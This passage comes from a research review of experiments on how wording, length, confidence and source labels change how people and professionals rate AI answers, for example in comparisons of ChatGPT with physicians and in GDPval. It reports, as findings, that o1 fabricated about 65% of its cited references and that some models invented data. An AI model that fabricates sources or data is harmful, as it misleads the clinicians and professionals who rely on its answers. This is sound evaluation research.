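A weakness of the main experiment is that the researchers asked the model to explain why it was or wasn't sure, so its reasons changed along with its tone. One short "not sure" explanation ended by recommending a different answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers gave each model its default explanation and asked it to rewrite the text with more or less confidence. In their example, a physics question about colliding carts, the explanation barely changed except for phrases such as "I am not entirely sure, but I believe". Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped about as much as before, with scores of 0.678 and 0.689 for the two models tested,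 so the benefit did not depend on the extra reasons for doubt.

In practice, hedges may be less informative than this. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that models' hedges and expressions of confidence often don't match the models' accuracy well.

People don't always notice a change in tone. In *But it sounded confident*, lay people rated medical chatbots as confident whether the advice was worded confidently or tentatively. One of the tentative replies was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", followed by advice to rest and drink water. Many readers would find that reassuring, and a single "probably" is a much weaker hedge than "I'm not sure". The replies also concerned different medical complaints, so tone was not the only difference.

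In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), the tone of an AI's explanation had no significant overall effect on people's confidence in their own predictions. But the tones included casual and neutral, which differ from confident and hesitant, and the explanations also gave a numerical prediction that may have mattered more than the tone.

Explicit confidence labels can also have a small effect on ratings. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, each labelled as high or low confidence. They rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Whether an answer was correct affected ratings about as much, and each factor explained less than 1% of the variation.

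### Length

Steyvers and colleagues used three kinds of explanation from GPT-3.5, with median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues think people were reading superficially and treating length as a cue to accuracy.

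Most participants knew too little about the subjects to judge the reasoning, and those who thought they knew more did little better. For GPT-3.5's answers, people who rated their own expertise on a topic above 50% scored 0.600 at separating right from wrong answers, against 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were members of the public rating their own expertise, so this result is weak evidence about professionals.

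In Hosking and colleagues' first study, raters gave longer texts higher overall scores, up to the point where the texts became repetitive. That was a correlation, and the longer texts may also have been more useful.

A small experiment suggests that errors can also be hard to spot in very short answers. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology to judge AI answers to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. The answers came from GPT-5 and ranged from 42 to 150 words. The researchers planted errors in seven of the answers by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch.

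The estimated false acceptance rate was about 75% for short answers, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. Participants recognised correct answers 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length. These figures are uncertain because the researchers sorted existing answers by length instead of writing short, medium and long versions of the same answer. This left only two or three faulty answers in each group, and the errors in the medium group may have been easier to spot. The participants had analytical jobs but were not judging questions from their own fields.

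### Styles that people prefer

Readers do not always prefer AI-style prose when the claims are the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote three versions of advice on each of eight personal finance problems, keeping the facts, numbers, recommendation and main reasoning the same. One version had the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, another the structured style of a financial planner, and the third the informal style of an online forum. The participants were 285 US adults.

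People who saw no label naming the source of the advice rated the planner's style better than the AI style on eight of ten measures, by 0.27 to 0.60 standard deviations. They found it more readable and higher in overall quality, trusted it more and thought it less likely to cause financial harm. Since both versions gave the same recommendation for the same reasons, the difference in perceived harm is close to inflation in the strict sense.

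The forum style was easier to read than the AI style, by 0.43 standard deviations, but people thought its source was less knowledgeable. So readability alone did not make advice seem authoritative. Each style combined tone, structure and framing, so the study cannot show which of them mattered. It also did not ask people to find errors, so it did not measure false acceptance.

Repeated AI rewriting can also make a text seem more credible. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one hedged and one assertive. Some read the originals, and others read versions that had passed through about a hundred rounds of AI-to-AI retelling. Readers found both retold versions more credible than the originals. They also rated the level of confidence as more appropriate in the retold versions, with averages of 4.74 versus 3.72 for the hedged text and 4.41 versus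 3.65 for the assertive one.

Repeated rewriting by AI systems made the hedged text more assertive and polished the already assertive one. Readers' intentions to act on the information did not increase correspondingly. The rewriting may also have removed or changed some claims, so polish may not explain the whole difference.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, the July 2026 study mentioned earlier, people preferred a different style of advice from the one that helped them most, even though they learned after each claim whether they had judged it correctly. The 98 lay participants could ask for advice before settling on an answer, and the researchers wrote it in eight patterns, including a plain statement of the key evidence, a step-by-step explanation and a series of probing questions.

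Overall, the share of correct judgements rose from 56% before advice to 72% after. The favourite pattern, which surrounded the evidence with loosely related background, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but this gain was not statistically significant. The step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by about 22 points, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that or the plain statement helped most. People also became more confident after every kind of advice, including the probing questions, which did not improve their accuracy.

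This study is better evidence about the gap between preference and accuracy than about the effect of wording. Some patterns left out or distorted information, so the content changed too. Each pattern was also used with only five claims, and no claim appeared with more than one pattern, so some patterns may have done well because their claims were easier to correct.

### Expert raters

Few experiments have tested wording with expert raters. A good test would have professionals judge answers in their own field that differ only in style. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with advice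 from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

The format strongly affected how often radiologists followed bad advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30% of the time with either the single diagnosis or the step-by-step explanation, but gave its top diagnosis 80% of the time with the list. Length is unlikely to be the reason, since the list had about 209 words and the step-by-step explanation about 189.

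But GPT-4's diagnoses also changed with the format. It was right in 75% of cases when it gave a single diagnosis, 80% when it explained step by step, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the top diagnosis. So the groups of radiologists did not all judge the same wrong answers, and some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations made the right diagnosis 12.2 percentage points more often than radiologists working alone. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant advantage. That comparison is fairer, but it leaves out many cases where the format could have mattered.

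## Blind comparisons of AI answers with those of professionals

Many blind comparisons have used professional raters, but few experiments on wording have. In these comparisons, one answer comes from an AI and the other from a professional, so the two differ in their claims as well as their style. A preference for the AI answer may reflect either difference.

### ChatGPT and the volunteer physicians

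The best-known comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023). They randomly drew 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians and other health workers volunteer answers to the public's medical questions. Moderators had verified the physicians' credentials. The exchanges dated from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so the physicians could not have used it. In December the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5.

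Three members of a five-person team of health professionals judged each pair of answers, making 585 evaluations in total. They saw the full question and both answers in random order. The researchers had removed phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Each rater chose the better answer, then scored both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for empathy or bedside manner.

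| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations preferring the answer | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Mean quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers of less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Mean empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic answers | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |

Secondary sources differ on the lengths of the answers. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, gives 180 words for ChatGPT's answers, but in the paper 180 words is the average length of the patients' questions. Physicians' answers had a mean length of 52 words, raised by a few long answers. Three quarters had about 62 words or fewer, and a quarter had 17 or fewer.

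In one published example, a person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that the person would probably be fine, should flush the eye and could call a poison hotline. ChatGPT's longer answer also explained how to rinse the eye, for how long, and which symptoms called for urgent care. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer and rated its quality 4.00 on average, compared with 3.33 for the physician's. ChatGPT's answer was more polished, but it also gave more instructions that the person could use.

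In two other examples, the raters' preferences did not match their own quality scores. A runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician's list of warning signs got the higher quality score, 4.67 against 4.33, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, which they scored much higher for empathy. When someone asked about a lingering cough, two of the three raters preferred the physician's answer, which suggested a decongestant and possible asthma, although ChatGPT's answer, which recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a doctor, had the higher average for quality. The raters also did not always prefer the longer answer.

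### Whether style caused the preference

The most obvious explanation for the preference for ChatGPT may be the length of its answers, which Ayers and colleagues tested by looking separately at longer physician answers. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT 78.6% of the time overall, 71.4% when the physician's answer was above the median length, and 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54% to 69%) when it was in the longest quarter.

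A bias towards length would produce this trend, but so would longer answers covering more of the question. The test also did not make the lengths equal. A physician answer needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, whereas three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. Length could therefore still explain part of the remaining 62% preference.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. Quality and empathy scores were also correlated, at 0.59 for the physicians' answers and 0.32 for ChatGPT's. A halo effect could explain this, but so could differences in effort, since a physician who spends more time on an answer is likely to be both kinder and more thorough.

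In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) asked trained students to score 13 features of each answer in 65 of the same question-and-answer pairs, using a three-point scale. The students did not know that AI was involved. ChatGPT's answers were more structured (2.04 against 1.29) and seemed much less hurried (1.11 against 2.42, where a higher score means more hurried). They offered more reassurance and acknowledged the patient's feelings more. They also contained more biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51) and encouraged follow-up more often. Because they differed in both style and content, the preference for ChatGPT's answers cannot be attributed to either alone.

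Another weakness is that all five raters were co-authors of the paper. They were not told which answers came from ChatGPT, but they may have guessed from the length and structure, which were left intact when a few phrases were removed. In a follow-up by Ruben and colleagues, 1,454 US adults each rated one answer. On average, they gave ChatGPT's answers higher scores for quality and trust, whatever the researchers told them about the source. This makes it less likely that the co-authors' involvement explains the original result, although the adults in the follow-up were lay people who could not easily check whether the medical content was accurate.

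Nobody scored accuracy separately, though the raters could consider it when judging quality. The study had no ground truth and no count of errors. In the press release, another rater, a nurse practitioner, described ChatGPT's information as "nuanced and accurate". That may be right, but there is no way to confirm it from the published scores.

The physicians were also a weak comparison group. They were volunteers writing to strangers, with no access to medical records and no reason to expect a panel to grade their answers. A seventeen-word reply may be sensible on a forum. The study is good evidence that health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to those volunteers had posted on Reddit, but much weaker evidence about what physicians could write with time and an incentive to be thorough.

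Newer models also do well in such comparisons. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors judged answers to health questions from Reddit on ten qualities. More than 90% of the ratings for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable on every quality except references. For replies by Reddit users tagged as physicians, at least 45% of the ratings were unfavourable on nine of the ten qualities.

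### Young doctors and long answers in Kenya

A much larger comparison, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), used 507 short case descriptions written by Kenyan nurses. Fifty-one doctors, over half of whom had less than a year of professional experience, wrote answers for the study. Five AI models answered the same cases: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, and DeepSeek-R1.

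Six Kenyan family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years of experience, worked in pairs and scored the answers on 11 aspects without knowing their source. The models scored higher on nine aspects. The table shows six of the 11, and 5 is the best score for each.

| Aspect | Doctors | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
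| Including all critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clarity and professionalism | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Leaving out unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

Unlike Ayers and colleagues, these researchers had experts score accuracy separately. The models led by about 1.5 to 2 points on accuracy and by 0.7 to 0.85 points on clarity. If the raters had been responding only to presentation, one might expect the largest gap in clarity, so the scores suggest a real difference in content. However, a halo effect could also have raised the accuracy scores.

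The answers again differed greatly in length. The doctors' answers had a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A 100-word answer has little room for rare diagnoses and safety warnings, so it will probably lose points for omissions. Surprisingly, the raters thought the models included hardly any more unnecessary information than the doctors did. They may have found nearly all the extra material useful, or they may have been lenient about padding. They did not reward length alone, since o3 scored highest on most aspects even though Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most.

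The instructions also favoured the models. Mwaniki and colleagues asked the doctors to reply as if advising a nurse, which let them assume that the reader already knew the basics. The doctors wrote by hand and typically took 10 to 15 minutes per case. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to draw on local guidelines. They say they did not intend the two tasks to be equivalent. However, they removed 231 incomplete or low-quality answers by doctors before drawing the sample, which should have raised the doctors' average.

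The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Nearly all the models' scores were close to the top of the rating scale, which can make these figures low even when raters mostly agree. Even so, the panel's average is a poor substitute for an answer key. The researchers add that length and structure may have revealed which answers came from AI.

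### Reviews and smaller medical comparisons

Other medical comparisons mostly favour AI answers for empathy, but their results for usefulness are less consistent. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies published between 2023 and early 2025. Six directly compared the empathy of AI and physicians' answers, and five of those favoured the AI. Across the four studies that could be pooled, AI answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60).

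That is a large difference, but the studies varied too much for the average to mean much. Patients rated the answers in some studies and professionals in others, and none was a randomised trial. Empathy is also, by definition, partly a matter of style. A warm answer deserves a high empathy score even if its medical advice is wrong, so the pooled result doesn't measure how much style inflates accuracy ratings.

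One exception is a Chinese study of questions from autistic patients, described by Richter and colleagues, in which raters thought ChatGPT's answers more empathetic but the physicians' more useful. They preferred the physicians' answers in 46.9% of cases and ChatGPT's in 34.9%, with most of the rest going to a Chinese model. In another study, on inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and specialists had almost identical empathy scores, 3.98 and 3.95. ChatGPT did worse when the questions came from longer consultations with several exchanges.

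*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest result for AI in the review. It compared GPT-4's answers with specialists' answers to 100 patient questions from a German website, 20 from each of five medical fields. According to Richter and colleagues, physicians rated the correctness of GPT-4's answers at 4.51 out of 5, against 3.55 for the specialists' answers, and judged fewer of GPT-4's answers to be potentially harmful. Patients also rated GPT-4's answers as more useful, 4.04 against 2.98, but could not tell which answers the physicians considered harmful. The patients' ratings alone would therefore have been poor evidence of safety, but the physicians' ratings make it harder to attribute the result to tone alone.

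*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) also found that chatbots did better than experts on accuracy and completeness, and gave misleading or potentially harmful answers less often. But the study used general questions about weight-loss surgery that the researchers expected chatbots to answer correctly. Chatbots' performance on such questions is weak evidence of how well they would handle cases that depend on a particular patient's history.

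### A drug information service where physicians won

Raters do not always prefer longer answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) used 70 consecutive questions about drug treatment submitted to an advisory service at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Physicians had asked 68 of them, and nearly all concerned particular patients. Three physicians acting as raters almost always preferred the answers from the service's physicians to ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT's were longer, with a median of 186 words compared with 77.

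| Rater's experience | Preferred the physicians' answer (of 70 pairs) | Physicians' answers marked as containing an error | ChatGPT's answers marked as containing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 years | 68 | 5 | 23 |
| 23 years | 70 | 12 | 39 |

All three gave the physicians' answers a median score of 5 for information quality and ChatGPT's a median of 2. ChatGPT's answers included two mistakes that a physician could catch without much research. They described tazobactam, a drug that doctors give with certain antibiotics, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a form of insulin, as a painkiller.

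ChatGPT's prose did not lead the raters to prefer its answers. The rater with four years of experience gave ChatGPT's and the physicians' answers the same median score for language, 5, but preferred the physicians' answer in 68 of the 70 pairs. The other two raters preferred the physicians' language.

This looks like the opposite of Ayers and colleagues' result, even though both studies used GPT-3.5 and the same five-point quality scale. However, the human answers in the two studies were very different. In Hannover, physicians and pharmacists drafted each answer and a senior physician approved it. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that an answer usually took 30 to 120 minutes. The questions were also harder, and ChatGPT received them in German, with unexplained abbreviations and no further instructions. It might have done better if the questions had been translated and it had been told to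 answer as a clinical pharmacologist.

The preference may also partly reflect a bias against AI, because blinding failed almost completely. The researchers had removed giveaway phrases, as Ayers and colleagues did, but the rater with one year of experience still identified ChatGPT's answer in 69 of 70 pairs, and the other two identified it in all 70. All three raters were also co-authors. A rater who recognises an AI answer may look harder for mistakes in it, although presenting insulin as a painkiller is an error that a rater would notice without looking hard.

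The raters agreed much better about which answer they preferred (0.94 out of 1) than about which answers contained errors (0.49). The most experienced rater marked 39 of ChatGPT's answers as wrong, while the rater with four years of experience marked 23, and the researchers had no answer key to settle who was right. The preference ratings also hid faults in the human answers. The most experienced rater preferred the physicians' answer all 70 times but marked 12 of those answers as containing errors, some of which were omissions.

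Other studies of drug advice have had different results. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study in which raters judged GPT-3.5's answers to clinicians' questions to be at least as good as physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. But the raters were neither independent nor blind. Since both AI and professionals have won almost every comparison on this kind of question, the results evidently depend heavily on the details of each study.

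### Standardised answers at Soroka hospital

Making the answers look alike can reduce the influence of style. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a study at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel. Five physicians, from internal medicine, obstetric anaesthesia and three branches of paediatrics, each submitted five dilemmas about treating real patients. They received four answers to each dilemma. Three came from AI systems: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and OpenEvidence, which was built for medical questions. A researcher trained in literature searches wrote the fourth without using a language model.

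The research team gave all 100 answers a similar layout, length and style of language. The physicians knew that one answer in each set was human but not which one. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including reliability, relevance, clarity and whether its length was appropriate. The AI and human answers received the same distribution of length scores, with a median of 4, so the attempt to equalise length seems to have worked.

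The human answers scored slightly higher for reliability (p = 0.042), new information (p = 0.034) and clarity (p = 0.010). For reliability and clarity, both kinds of answer had a median score of 4, but the upper quartile was 5 for the human answers and 4 for the AI answers. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.10).

These differences could easily be due to chance. When researchers test eight questions, some p-values may fall below 0.05 even if there is no real difference. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.006 here, and none of the three results meets that threshold. All the ratings came from only five people, so one physician's tastes could have affected the result considerably.

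The study cannot establish that AI answers lose their advantage once they lose their style, because its questions, models and human writers all differed from those in the studies that favoured AI. Shortening an AI answer to match a human one may also remove useful claims. A direct test would give comparable physicians the same answers before and after standardisation. Ben Shitrit and colleagues ran an earlier stage in which the physicians questioned the AI systems directly, but it used different dilemmas and the physicians knew which system they were using.

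An independent researcher who did not know the source of the answers checked whether each cited work existed, whether its details were correct and whether it was relevant. In the blinded stage, 839 of the AI systems' 1,091 references (77%) existed. About 65% of o1's references were fabricated, but none of OpenEvidence's or the human writers' were. Yet physicians were about as satisfied with o1's answers as with the others, and satisfaction with AI answers correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of their references.

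Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that this may reflect automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A simpler explanation is that the physicians did not look up the references, since they were rating each answer's usefulness and had not been asked to check its sources. The result is not a false acceptance rate for medical claims, because an answer with an invented reference can still contain sound advice, and the study did not measure whether the advice was correct. It does mean that a physician's satisfaction with an answer is poor evidence that its sources exist, even when the answers have a uniform style.

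### GDPval and professional work outside medicine

GDPval, the OpenAI study, extends these comparisons to 44 occupations, including law, finance, engineering and journalism. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks and used 220 of them for the published comparisons. The professionals who devised the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and drew on their own work, so the human answers were much stronger than a volunteer's reply on Reddit.

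In the original results, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. This measure counts ties as successes, so a model that tied with the professional every time would score 100%.

Patwardhan and colleagues also sorted the graders' written reasons for preferring the human work. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions. Gemini and Grok often left out a promised file or ignored the data that came with the task. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, though every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

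Formatting clearly affected graders' preferences, but much of that effect was legitimate. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then used a longer prompt to tell GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and graders' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. This increase is only a rough estimate of the effect of better presentation, because the researchers also told GPT-5 to avoid wordiness and check that it had done what the task required, so some of the gain may have come from better content.

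Claude had the best results on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. This fits Claude's strength in appearance, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations.

The written reasons are limited evidence about bias. The researchers assigned each comparison only one main reason, so a report that lost because of its layout might also have contained a wrong total. And if neat formatting made a grader trust a calculation without checking it, the grader would probably write that the calculation was accurate. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, compared with nearly seven hours for a professional to do the work, so graders had time for serious checking but usually not for redoing the task.

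The researchers also asked other experts how serious GPT-5's failures were. These experts considered about 29% of the losing work bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5's work was actually better. This second review covered only comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, so it could not find errors that the first graders missed in GPT-5's winning work, which matter most for whether its ratings were inflated.

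Scores have risen quickly since then. Aman Arora's (2025) review of GDPval discusses a rate of 70.9% wins or ties in December 2025, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5.2. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Graders therefore preferred the professionals' work to GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons. OpenAI's results for its later model GPT-6 Astra do not include GDPval, but they include a health test with scores adjusted for length, a sensible precaution because AI answers tend to be much longer.

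### What a preference can show

Blind preferences are most useful when the raters resemble the eventual users. If experienced lawyers spend an hour reviewing an AI memo and a colleague's and prefer the AI memo, a law firm has good reason to be interested, however much of that preference comes from presentation rather than substance.

It is much harder to work out how much of a preference is inflation. As a simplification, suppose that content and style each add to a rating:

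difference in ratings = effect of content + effect of style

Ayers and colleagues measured a difference of 0.87 points in quality in ChatGPT's favor, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of content from that of style. All of it could come from better content, or much of it could come from style. Content could even have counted against ChatGPT, with style more than making up for it.

Researchers could separate inflation due to style from differences in content by taking each pair of answers and writing both the physician's claims and the chatbot's claims in each of their styles. Different experts would then rate each of the four versions without seeing the others. Comparing styles with the same claims would measure inflation, while comparing claims in the same style would measure the difference in content. The Soroka study attempted only to compare claims in the same style. The financial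 advice experiment by Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha compared styles with the same claims, but its raters were lay people.

A preference also doesn't show how often either answer is wrong. The Hannover raters could recognise the better answer almost every time and still disagree about where the errors were.

AI answers may win these comparisons for reasons other than style. Most of the medical studies used models that are now old, and later models have improved greatly on tests where style doesn't affect the score. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. GPT-5.5 solved 35% of the hardest tier, and OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the newer model scored 98% on a revised version of the tier. A mathematics score doesn't prove that a model gives good medical or legal advice, but gains this large make it implausible that only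 the prose has improved.

The simplest explanation for many recent AI wins may therefore be that the AI answers were better. Raters could still have overrated the accuracy of answers that deserved to win. This becomes harder to detect as models improve, because the remaining errors are fewer and may be harder for raters to find.

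## Experiments on raters who know or guess that the answer came from AI

Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer can also affect its score. If raters distrust AI, learning that a chatbot wrote an answer may lower their rating of it, while the chatbot's polished prose raises it. The two effects can cancel out and leave a score that looks fair. The equation for comparing AI and human answers therefore needs a third term:

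difference in ratings = effect of content + effect of style + effect of believed source

In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the source label independently of the text to isolate the last term. They asked 142 people, most of them under 35, how much they trusted answers to health questions. Some participants read answers by health professionals, and others read GPT-4's answers of similar length. Each participant saw three answers labelled as a professional's and three labelled as AI's, regardless of who had written them. The table shows average trust on a five-point scale.

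| True author | Labelled as a professional's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

When the labels were truthful, raters trusted the professionals' answers more than GPT-4's (4.01 versus 3.87). When both answers had the same label, they trusted GPT-4's more, by 0.06 or 0.11 points depending on the label. The AI label lowered trust by 0.20 to 0.25 points, enough to reverse GPT-4's lead. That lead could be due to content or style, because the researchers checked the answers for length, format, relevance and harmful content but did not make their claims identical.

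### Lay readers, physicians and GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied both lay readers and physicians. The journal NEJM AI published a version of this preprint in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate by choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and the other 44%, for which most verdicts were maybe or no, as low accuracy.

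In one experiment, 96 lay participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Average rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

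Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and found them easier to understand. They did not rate the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the low-accuracy ones. Some low-accuracy answers may not have been wrong, because the physicians could choose "maybe" when a claim was debatable or depended on the patient's situation, so the 87% is not necessarily a false acceptance rate.

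Length is an unlikely explanation here, since the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the two groups of AI answers averaged 44 and 40, a difference that was not significant. Clearer prose is a more plausible explanation. One doctor's advice on taping an athlete's fingers was full of typing errors, while GPT-3's was in clean, simple sentences. GPT-3 was not always more assertive. When someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor began with "No" and explained why, but GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help.

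Shekar and colleagues then compared six physicians who rated a mixture of doctors' and AI answers blind with three who knew which answers came from AI. All nine judged accuracy, completeness and "strength", which meant how definitive an answer's claims were. Strength in this sense is close to assertiveness.

The blinded physicians' ratings of the two kinds of answer did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.23), strength (p = 0.57) or completeness (p = 0.27). The physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower on all three (p = 0.003 for strength and far below 0.001 for accuracy and completeness).

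This looks like a bias against AI, but the groups were made up of different people, and three physicians is a very small sample. Those three had also rated the AI answers first, as members of the original panel of four, and the doctors' answers later. If they had become more lenient in the meantime, the result would look the same. The p-values are tiny because there were 150 answers of each kind, so they are little evidence that three other physicians would have rated the answers the same way.

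The result also casts some doubt on the lay experiment. The four physicians who sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy knew that AI had written them. If that knowledge made them too strict, some of the answers that lay readers supposedly overtrusted were more accurate than their classification suggests. But the strict physicians may have been right and the blinded ones too lenient, and the study had no independent answer key to check either group's ratings against.

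### Labels assigned at random

Randomly assigning the label avoids comparing different kinds of rater. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 psychiatrists, over half of them still in training, notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told about half the psychiatrists that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the rest that the patient's own psychiatrist had written the same text.

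The psychiatrists rated the summaries at 3.07 out of 5 when they thought AI had written them and 3.48 when they thought a psychiatrist had. Correct recommendations scored 3.13 with the AI label and 3.61 with the human one. Wrong recommendations scored low with either label, at 1.75 with the AI label and 1.86 with the human one.

The label had less effect on ratings of a summary's accuracy than on ratings of its usefulness. Maslej and colleagues suggest that judging accuracy made the psychiatrists compare the summary with the full note, so their general opinion of AI had less influence. Part of the preference may have been reasonable, because a psychiatrist who has treated the patient knows things that are not in the notes.

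Only some physicians rate advice lower when they think it came from AI. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists rated X-ray advice lower when it seemed to come from AI, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated correct advice higher when it was labelled as AI. Lower ratings also do not guarantee better decisions, since wrong advice in *Do as AI say* made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had.

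Lay people mostly prefer answers labeled as human. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated medical advice as 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathetic when they believed it came from a human instead of AI. They found it equally easy to understand under both labels, so the label affected their trust in the advice but not its apparent fluency.

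*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In the experiment, 505 US adults rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Different groups read that the comments came from a human, from AI or from one assisted by the other, and a final group saw no label.

Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label, while sound comments averaged about 3.8 regardless of label. The human label therefore made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. The interaction between label and fallacy had an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.44, where 0.14 already counts as large. People who saw comments labelled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance, also spent about three minutes less on the task than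 the others, which suggests that they read less critically.

The psychiatrists had shown nearly the opposite pattern, with the label making a clear difference only to correct recommendations. This may be because the errors they saw were more obvious. A psychiatrist can easily see that cutting the dose of a drug that is working is a mistake, whoever suggests it. The fallacies were harder to spot. Nahar and colleagues took them from a collection of comments on which even expert annotators often disagreed. A label probably matters most when raters cannot tell from the content whether it contains an error.

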